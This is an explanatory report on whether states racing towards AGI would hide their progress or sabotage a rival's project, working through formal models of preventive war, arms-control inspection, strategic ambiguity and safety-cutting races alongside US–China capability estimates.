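# Secrecy and sabotage in a race to artificial general intelligence

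## What exactly is being asked, and what should a reader know first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Companies in the United States and China are working towards it, and many people in and around government think it could shift power between states. The question here is how a government would act if it believed a rival was close to building AGI.

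The question involves two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is how much a state reveals about its own project. Hiding the project's existence, progress, location or weaknesses all counts as concealment. The second is whether to damage a rival's project, perhaps through a cyber attack that the state can deny. A state can do either without the other, but the decisions affect each other because a government that cannot see what its rival has must guess whether an attack is worth the risk.

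No public evidence shows that any state has reached AGI or has sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project for strategic reasons. Writers therefore argue from formal models, from nuclear and cyber history, from exercises in which people play out a crisis, and from what governments and companies do now. Even if a motive makes sense in a model, only a record of conduct can show that leaders act on it.

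### Terms

Some definitions of AGI demand more than others. *Superpowers and AGI* (Stokes, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it broadly, as systems that achieve human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but most of them add that the system does valuable work with some autonomy. Participants in an expert panel of the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions built on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone over long periods, or change military outcomes. This last approach is the most useful for a government judging whether a rival threatens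 it, because the rival's system could automate weapons research long before anyone agrees to call it AGI.

Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the debate stems from a fear that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence by speeding up AI research.

Compute is the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. An attacker might destroy or disrupt a rival's compute, or steal its weights. Theft helps the thief catch up without necessarily slowing the victim. Sabotage here means deliberate damage or disruption, by cyber or physical means. The leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and the follower is the state behind it.

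Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He adds that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. In that case, there may be no agreed threshold for AGI and no single moment when the follower learns that the leader has crossed it.

### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. People who talk about "pre-emptive" sabotage of an AI project often mean preventive sabotage. When a company trains a large model, a would-be saboteur fears the position the company will be in a year or two later, not an imminent attack. The distinction is harder to draw if the rival seems to be weeks away from a system that could disarm its opponent, but even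 then the attacker is responding to a growing capability rather than an order to strike.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why a rational state might attack preventively. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. A shift in power does not by itself rule out such a bargain, because the rising state could offer the declining one concessions now and promises for later. The obstacle is the commitment problem: once the rising state is strong, it will have every reason to break its promises, and no court or police force stands above states to enforce them.

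A baker with an apprentice faces the same difficulty. The apprentice promises not to open a shop across the road once he has learned the trade, and he may mean it. But no contract binds him, and the baker can see that in two years the apprentice will have the skill, the customers' goodwill and good reason to change his mind. So the baker dismisses him now, although both would have been better off if the apprentice had stayed and kept his promise.

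Fearon put the argument into a small model. Two states divide something of value in every period, and the winner of a war decides the division from then on. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁ and, from the next period onward, with the higher probability p₂. War costs the declining state c, and each state values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. When its new strength arrives, the rising state will demand as much as its opponent can bear to give. The declining state foresees this, and attacking at once is the better choice for it whenever

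δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

or roughly, when the coming loss of power is large next to the cost of fighting. Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let the prize be worth 1 a year, let δ be 0.9, let the rising state's chance of victory go from 50 to 80 per cent, and let war cost the declining state 1. Fighting today is then worth 4 to the declining state. Giving way is worth at most 1.9, even if the rising state hands over the entire prize for the first year, because from the second year on the declining state keeps only a tenth of it.

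On this account, as Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It need not expect an invasion. This fits AI well, because a government might expect no attack from a rival with AGI and still dread years of bargaining with a state that had better weapons, faster research and a larger economy.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that war settles the dispute for good, whereas a cyber attack on a data centre may only delay the victim, who then rebuilds and poses the same problem again. The second is that both states agree about the balance of power, but nobody knows the balance in AI that well. Fearon's other explanation for war covers this second case. Leaders have private information about their own strength, and they have reasons to misrepresent it to get a better deal. His article therefore bears on both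 the decision to conceal, through private information, and the decision to attack, through the commitment problem.

The size of the jump from p₁ to p₂ is also disputed. Stokes argues that AGI would not by itself make a state dominant, because the state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a tolerable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. Fearon himself, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contends that AGI would give no state either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the follower has less to fear than in the most alarming scenarios, and so less reason to attack.

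### The laboratories, the governments and the gap

In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop AI. The government buys from them, regulates them and tries to slow foreign competitors through export controls on chips. China's developers are also companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, most of which publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. The Chinese state directs these companies more closely than the American government directs theirs. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, describes a system that ties AI models to Party-state governance and shapes how firms align, deploy and export them.

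Neither the American nor the Chinese government sees everything its own AI industry does. In the United States, the government's main point of contact for testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with companies on evaluations and assesses both American and foreign systems. But laboratories often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from the autumn of 2026. Beijing has more power to give orders, but it does not necessarily know what engineers have built, and a market with more than 1,100 language models must be hard for a ministry to follow. Statements about what "the United States" or "China" knows about its own progress are therefore simplifications.

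Analysts usually express the gap between the two countries as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single scale, found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. On cyber skills alone, which bear on sabotage, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

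The newest estimate, from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026), is a lag of up to nine months. It is closer to a forecast than a measurement, because it assumes that tighter rules on renting chips abroad and new defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) will hold Chinese developers back. The article also gives the leading models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of tests: 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model.

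A month earlier, by contrast, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* had reported an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The gap on that measure had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a gap in scores doesn't show how many months one model is behind another, because near the top of a test a long stretch of progress may add only a point or two. The lag in months is more useful to a government wondering how much time it has, and six to nine months is a fair reading of the evidence for late 2026.

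Even the estimate of the lag is based on release dates. The ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months to the American lead to allow for models that American laboratories have built but not released, which is a personal estimate. It also draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on how much Chinese developers have gained from American ones. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation removes about half of that. If these figures are anywhere near right, Chinese developers are close behind partly because they have access to American models.

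### Is there a race to AGI?

American officials often speak as if there were a race to artificial general intelligence. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". It is much less clear whether China is in the same race.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want a powerful general-purpose technology and are building every layer of it, from chips to applications. The Jamestown Foundation interprets the same policies differently. It traces AGI from local programmes in Beijing and elsewhere, starting in 2020, to the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which tied AGI-linked targets to national modernisation. It treats frontier research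 and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy.

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. In 2017 the Chinese term for AGI could safely be read as "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so that reading is now less plausible. The separate listing is good evidence that planners now see AGI as distinct, but weaker evidence of how much money or priority they give it, since a long plan mentions many things.

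Stokes considered four ways to interpret what is happening in China and concluded that the Chinese approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. That judgement seems the best supported of those available. Stokes still recommended that Washington run an exercise on when it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI.

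Some critics think that the companies that profit from the race did much to bring it about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, he warned that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large Pentagon contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "must win the AI war".

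The article concedes that some advocates of this view are sincere. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the research institutes that shaped American policy on China, so the publisher is itself connected to the debate. The commercial history explains why the race story spread so easily in Washington, and it is a reason to check the story against Chinese sources. But a claim can be true even when the people making it have an interest in it, so this history cannot settle what Beijing wants.

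Companies are competing closely to build the best models, within a rivalry between two states, one of which talks about AGI far more than the other. The Federation of American Scientists panel cautioned against calling this a simple or symmetric race, and that caution seems right.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its actual state. Even if a disarming strike by AGI is technically infeasible, fear that a rival is about to achieve it could lead a government to attack. Proposals to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (2025), also depend on those beliefs. American policy already offers a mild example. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past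 year, yet people in Washington still say that China is catching up or about to win. When Qian asked there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A government that thinks this way will act on how close it believes its rival is, even if that belief is wrong.

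## When does hiding progress protect a state from attack, and when does it invite one?

Governments act on how close they believe a rival is to AGI, so the rival can try to shape that belief by choosing what to show. It can hide four things: that a project exists, how far it has got, where it is, and how weak it is, meaning how easily an attacker could damage the project and how little the owner could do in return. A state can hide some of these and advertise others. It might announce a national AI programme without revealing which buildings house it, or build a huge data centre that satellites can see without disclosing what the model inside can do.

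The reasoning about this choice comes mostly from formal models, with some help from the Cold War.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to show

If a state reveals its progress, rivals may copy its work. Even knowing only that a method works helps them, because they can stop spending money on the alternatives. A rival that knows what is coming can also prepare countermeasures, or attack the project before it is finished. And a state that plans to use a new capability by surprise has to keep it secret until then.

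A capability that nobody else knows about cannot deter rivals, win its owner better terms in a negotiation, or give allies a reason to stay. A state with peaceful intentions also wants its rival to see them, so that the rival does not attack out of fear.

Fearon points out that leaders misrepresent their strength to get a better deal, so their word alone may not be believed. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have nonetheless found many ways to prove their capabilities without giving up much. An AI developer might do so by letting foreign experts set its model a problem and watch the result. If strength is often this easy to prove, a strong state that keeps quiet has probably decided that it is better off hiding its strength.

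Some capabilities lose their value when the other side learns of them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works if the enemy knows about it, but a technique for disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because it feared the Soviet navy would build quieter ones. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to regain even part of its tracking ability.

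A state that keeps a capability secret deters nobody with it. If it claims to have the capability without proving it, its rival may not believe the claim. If it demonstrates the capability, the rival may learn enough to defend itself. In 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage", but this gives no rule for choosing between them.

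*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2019) argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it with something similar and doubt that the adversary could respond with countermeasures. They are more likely to conceal one that they can't replace and that the adversary could counter easily. The 2017 essay has an example of each. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an early-1980s American programme for interfering with Soviet command systems. It was hard to replace and fairly easy to counter, so the Americans kept it hidden. But when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept such traffic was hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

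A state can also disclose only part of its progress. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while, according to one of the deception's architects, it fed Soviet spies false details about how. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends that states generally show what their forces can do and hide the technical data. He also argues against extreme secrecy on purely military grounds, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may find that it fails in war. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that partial disclosure could harm a rival by leading it to spend heavily on defences against a new system it only half understands.

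Green and Long's conditions apply differently to an AI model and to the tools of sabotage. A state could show that its model had solved a hard problem in weapons design without explaining how it trained the model, and the model would still work. But an unpatched flaw in the software that runs a rival's data centre is useless once the rival knows about it. A state that has found such a flaw therefore has good reason to hide it, which makes the flaw hard to use as a threat.

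### The attack condition

Green and Long discuss deterrence and fighting wars. Writing the follower's choice as a calculation makes the effect of secrecy on preventive attack easier to see. Let p be the follower's estimate of the chance that the leader is close to AGI. Let L be what the follower would lose if the leader reached AGI, q the chance that an attack would stop the leader, and c what the follower would lose by attacking, including from any retaliation.

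If the follower does nothing, it expects to lose pL. If it attacks, it pays c for certain, and it still loses L if the leader was close and the attack failed, which has a probability of p(1 − q). Attacking is therefore the better choice when

pL > c + p(1 − q)L

which simplifies to

pqL > c

The follower attacks when p is greater than c/(qL). The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how these variables combine.

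| Situation | L | q | c | The follower attacks when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower knows where the project is | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| The leader hides the site | 100 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.8 |
| The site is known, but the leader can retaliate | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.8 |
| The site is known, but the follower fears the leader's success less | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.8 |
| The leader hides the site and can retaliate | 100 | 0.25 | 40 | never (the threshold is 1.6) |

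Each kind of concealment affects a different part of the condition. A state hides a project's existence or progress to lower p. Hiding the project's location lowers q, although for a cyber attack the location that matters is its place on a network, not its physical site. Hiding the state's weakness keeps the follower from learning that q is higher, or c lower, than the follower had supposed.

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AGI project into three groups, which fit the same scheme. A state can harden the project, conceal it or make it easier to repair, all of which lower q. It can threaten retaliation, which raises c. Or it can reassure the follower with transparency or shared technology, so the follower has less to fear from leaving the project alone. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation work badly against cyber attacks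 and other covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. So c may be low for the attacks a follower is most tempted to make.

Now suppose that the leader's project may be either near to AGI or distant from it, and that the leader says nothing in either case. The follower learns nothing from the silence, so it acts on its prior, the probability it already gave to the project being near. If the follower knows the site and its prior is 0.3, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15. That is less than the cost of 20, so the follower holds back. If the project is in fact near, silence has protected it, because the follower would have attacked had it known. With a prior of 0.5, the expected benefit is 25, so the follower attacks whether the project is near or distant, and half of those attacks hit projects that posed no immediate threat.

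Silence about progress therefore protects a state only when suspicion is already low. In this example, hiding the site protects the project at higher levels of suspicion, until the follower is 80 per cent sure that the leader is close.

Concealment can also invite an attack if the follower discovers it, so a state that can't keep a site secret for long may be safer building it openly. Suppose the follower with a prior of 0.3 believes that nine in ten near projects would have a secret site but only three in ten distant ones would. If its spies find a secret site, it should raise its estimate to about 0.56. It also knows where to strike, so q is back at 0.5. The expected benefit of attacking is now 28, and the follower attacks. Had the leader built the same site openly, the follower's estimate would have fallen to about 0.06, because few near projects would be open, and it would have held back.

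The follower has a strong incentive to find out whether the project is near. If it puts the probability of this at 0.5 and learns nothing more, its best choice is to attack, with an expected loss of 45. If it could find out for certain, it would attack only if the project was near, and its expected loss would fall to 35. It should therefore accept a loss of up to 10 to get that information, which is half the loss from carrying out an attack.

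The condition leaves out the follower's option to wait a month and see what its spies report. It also leaves out the chance that the leader rebuilds after a successful attack and the possibility that a leader with a very capable system would retaliate more harshly than one without. These omissions mostly make an attack look more attractive than it is, but waiting is a real alternative only while the follower thinks it has time.

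### Can a harmless state prove that it is harmless?

At a prior of 0.5, a state whose project is far from AGI suffers a needless attack, so it would gain a great deal by proving how far it has to go. This incentive is the first step in what economists call the unravelling argument.

If second-hand car dealers can all get an honest inspection report, the dealer with the best car will show his to every customer. Customers will then think less of the cars without reports, so the dealer with the second-best car will show his too, and so on until only the worst car has no report and customers can tell it is the worst. If the same thing happened with AI projects, those far from AGI would allow inspections, and the follower would conclude that any project that refused was close to it.

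At a prior of 0.3, the follower isn't attacking anyone, so a project far from AGI gains nothing by proving that it is far away, and the process need not start. When suspicion is higher, the argument depends on harmless projects being able to prove safely that they are harmless, and often they can't.

A state sometimes can't prove that it lacks a capability. Its government can show visitors a data centre in which nobody is training anything dangerous, but it can't show them that no other data centre exists. Lindsey's point about easy proof doesn't help here, since it concerns proving strength, which a state can do with one demonstration.

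Sometimes a state can prove that its project is far from AGI, but doing so can expose it to attack later. In the worked example, a distant project with a p of 0.1 is safe today even if the follower knows the site, because the benefit of attacking is only 5. If the owner continues the project, p will be 0.5 in three years. The benefit of attacking will then be 12.5 if the site is still secret, and the follower will hold back. If inspections have revealed the site, the benefit will be 25 and the follower will attack. A state with a distant project that it plans to continue therefore refuses inspection, as does a state close to AGI, so the follower can't tell from a refusal which one it faces.

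*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory on this difficulty. In its model, one state can arm, and the other can respond with war or by arming too. Both do better if the first state agrees not to arm in exchange for a more generous settlement. In each period, secret arming costs the first state k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. The first state can open itself to inspection, which raises τ, or stay closed, which leaves the other state to rely on spies and satellites.

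For a closed deal to hold, the arming state must gain at least as much from keeping its promise as from cheating, which requires that

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is everything the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than with its cheating punished, and δ discounts the next period, as in Fearon's model. The left-hand side is the largest reward the deal can offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the other state detects it or because the weapons appear. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises the left-hand side, and Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring that makes a deal hold the transparency requirement.

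If inspection had no drawbacks, the two states could always reach a deal by improving the monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, however strong the temptation. On this view, distrust alone can't explain why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that it is rare because inspectors see more than compliance. They may learn how to attack the site or how strong the state's other forces are, and some may be spies who can recruit informants. A deal must therefore also meet a security requirement, which is that the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. To use invented numbers again, if a deal needs inspections that detect at least 70 per cent of cheating, but any that detect more than 60 per cent would also give the inspecting state the means for a tempting attack, then no deal is possible even though both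 states want one.

Coe and Vaynman expect this trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place next to other secrets. Nuclear reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can monitor the production of bomb material without seeing much else. But a state could turn that material into a bomb at any of its many military bases, disguising the work as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to all of them to enforce a ban. Inspections threaten a state less if it has a free press and civilian firms own the relevant sites.

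Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on three very different periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, but the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had little left to hide, because it expected the United States to use what they learned against the regime. The trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting military secrets also came up in nearly every Cold War negotiation. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. However, a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always claim to be worried about spies, and earlier scholars thought that domestic politics was the greater obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object because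 the trade-off prevents the inspections that would satisfy them. This is plausible but hard to prove from records of what officials said.

AI looks like a difficult case by these criteria. Large data centres are easy to see and usually privately owned, which should make it possible to agree on how many chips they hold. But to find out how close a project is to AGI, inspectors would need to examine its models and training methods, which are what a competitor would copy. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic secrets as well as its military ones. If they are right, those running harmless projects can't easily show that they are harmless, and a rival can learn little from the fact that a project is closed.

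### Does secrecy cause war or prevent it?

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, begin by observing that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, not from economic growth that would have happened anyway. If the state's rival can see the decision perfectly, there is peace, because the state knows that trying to arm would bring on a preventive war and so doesn't try. If the rival can't see the decision, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

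The attack condition can be used to estimate how often such an attack would hit the wrong target. Suppose the leader can choose whether to build in secret. The leader would always build if the follower never attacked on suspicion, but if the leader always built, the follower would always attack and the money spent on building would be wasted. Both sides therefore act unpredictably, and the leader builds just often enough to keep the follower undecided, which is 40 per cent of the time when the site is known. An attack then has a 60 per cent chance of hitting a leader that was building nothing. A more effective attack makes this mistake more likely. If q were 1, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and four attacks in five would hit a state that was building nothing.

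Debs and Monteiro assume that investments are sometimes hard to see. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask where the uncertainty comes from. In their models, two states begin with no secrets. Each invests in military capacity, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight a war whose outcome depends on their investments. Across a large class of such models, Meirowitz and Sartori find that the states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

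A state whose rival is certain of its strength can save money by quietly arming less than the rival expects, so the certainty doesn't last. Burglar alarms work similarly. If every burglar believes the sign on the gate, a householder can stop paying for the alarm and leave the sign up. Once enough householders do that, burglars start trying the doors, and alarms become worth paying for again. Meirowitz and Sartori use their result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and why they so often disagree about the balance of power. For AI, it implies that rivals would remain unsure of each other's strength even if the technology were easy to observe, because each would work to keep the other unsure.

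In both of these accounts, secrecy makes war more likely. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes conditions under which secrecy can leave both sides better off. In its model, a big power faces a small, unarmed one that can pay to develop advanced weapons, with some chance of success. The small power can admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. The big power's leader may be a dove who won't attack an unarmed country, a hawk who attacks even an armed one, or an opportunist who attacks only if he thinks the small power is unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces. The big power can't rule out that the small power's leader is what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning that he might, for example, pass the weapons to terrorists.

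If inspectors always reveal the truth, opportunists can safely attack an unarmed country, so every small power tries to arm. If nobody ever reveals anything, an unarmed country enjoys what Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt", since an opportunist can't be sure that it is defenceless. It then has less need for real weapons, and often goes without them if they are expensive enough. Hawks and doves in the big power are never worse off, because they would act the same way whatever the inspectors found, and they would rather face fewer armed countries. When weapons are expensive enough, even the opportunists are better off. But ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed, and others to leave alone a country they could have defeated.

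Unravelling fails in this model even though states can prove whether they are armed perfectly and at almost no cost. Unarmed states refuse inspection because opportunists would attack if they knew. Armed states also hide their status, because a country that unexpectedly showed its weapons would lead the big power to suspect that the country's leader was crazy, and some of the big power's leaders who would otherwise have held back would attack. Inspectors can verify weapons but not intentions, so a state may hide good evidence about its weapons for fear of what its rival would infer about its intentions.

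In another version, the big power can speak first. Hawks and doves send a conciliatory message, and the small power stays closed and arms less often. Some opportunists send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, because only they would act on the answer. The small power then always tries to arm, so a demand for inspections can cause the arming it was meant to uncover.

Transparency leads to peace in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* and to an arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*. The results differ mainly because a state that has visibly not armed is left alone by its rival in the first paper but attacked by an opportunist in the second. The first assumption is closer to the truth for the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons and neither would attack the other on learning that it had no AGI. Between these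 two, secrecy about progress is more likely to cause a mistaken preventive attack than to prevent an opportunistic one. Keeping a rival unsure in order to deter it would matter more for a smaller state without nuclear weapons, or if AGI let one side pressure the other without going to war.

An opportunist attacks a state because the state is weak, while a preventive attacker does so because the state is about to become strong. A state with a nearly finished AGI project could attract both, since the project would frighten others but not yet protect the state. Such a state would want its rival to believe that the project is either years from completion or already finished.

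### A state that believes its rival is close

What a state should hide or show also depends on its own progress. A state that is well behind gains little safety by hiding its progress, because nobody has much reason to launch a preventive attack on its project. It does have reason to hide how weak it is, because a rival that knew could drive a harder bargain. It should also hide any preparations for sabotage and how much it knows about the rival's project, since a rival with warning would patch its systems or move the work elsewhere.

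A lagging state that claims to be almost level, whether to win better terms or to keep its allies from drifting towards the rival, risks being attacked. The rival has only one estimate of how close the state is, so a claim convincing enough to win concessions is also convincing enough to provoke an attack. With the numbers used earlier, a laggard that raised its rival's estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 would have made itself a target, and it would have no advanced AI with which to respond. It does better to reveal other strengths. A nuclear power can remind its rival of its missiles without making them less effective, and if Fearon is right that AGI would give no reliable defence against a well-prepared nuclear force, those missiles will still protect it after the rival builds AGI.

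Two states that are level are in more danger, because each has good reason to think the other may be close to AGI. Their estimates of each other's progress are likely to fall in the range where silence no longer protects a state and a follower attacks on suspicion. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety.

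Kreps's case for openness is strongest when the two sides are level, but that is also when they are most tempted to ignore it, because a level competitor can use a revealed method at once and may take the lead with it. Partial disclosure is more realistic. Each side could show the other its test results, as Holmes's advice suggests, while keeping its methods and the layout of its sites secret. Whether that would calm a nervous rival depends on the results, since a very good score is also evidence that a state is close to AGI. Bluffing about being far ahead is riskier still, because the state is safe only if its rival decides that it is too late to attack. If the rival decides that it still has a few weeks, the bluff provokes the attack.

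A leading state has the most to gain from concealment, because the truth would push its rival's estimate of its progress above the threshold for attack. It can stay silent, understate its progress, and disperse or hide the work. Understatement is a leader's most useful bluff, since outsiders find it hard to show that a laboratory has a better model than it admits to. It is also the most damaging bluff if exposed, because the rival will then distrust every later reassurance, even true ones.

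A leader that would rather be open needs a way to make its good intentions believable. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes one. In its model, a declining state that practises limited containment, short of war, gives a rising state less reason to fake cooperation. If the rising state cooperates anyway, its cooperation is more credible, which can be enough to avert a preventive war even if a large shift in power is coming. Preventive war is rational in the model only when the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals conflict. By this reasoning, a follower's export controls might make a leader's restraint easier to believe, but they would not help if the two governments were already convinced of each other's hostility.

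The leader may have reason to hide its progress only until it has a system that can protect it or help it retaliate. At that point it will want its rival to know what the system does, though it can still hide how it works. The follower can work this out too, so the closer it thinks the leader is to having such a system, the less silence will reassure it. If AGI arrives gradually, as Stokes thinks it may, the leader will have no obvious moment to stop hiding, and it may keep concealing a system that could have deterred an attack.

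## How does knowledge of a rival's position change the way states race?

Even if neither state would attack the other's project, what each knows about the other can affect how fast it works and how many precautions it skips. A newspaper editor who knows that a rival paper has nothing on a story can have the facts checked again, but she may not bother if she knows that the rival will print tonight.

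Most work on this question consists of formal models. In most of them, the danger is an accident that harms everyone, such as developers losing control of a system. The models leave out the risk of war.

### A race that the best team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

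A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so it seldom decides the race when μ is large.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose. Suppose first that the n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Trimming s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

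s = μ/(en)

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second. The best team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least e. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by lowering its own safety level to overtake it.

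The table applies these formulas to two bitter rivals, with e at 1 and μ at 2.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's safety level | 1 | half its capability | its lead, up to 1 |
| Risk of disaster if capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| Risk of disaster if capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average risk over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

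Public information makes some of these races safer. In half of the possible pairs, the weaker team has less than half the capability of the stronger one, and public information cuts the average risk from a third to a sixth because the leader can see that it has time. In the other half, the teams are closer, and public information doubles the risk from a third to two-thirds. This increase is larger than the decrease in the lopsided races, so the average risk across all pairs goes up.

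Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was always safest, but that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. With enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) both at 0.5, the average risk is 50 per cent if the teams know nothing, 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both capabilities are public.

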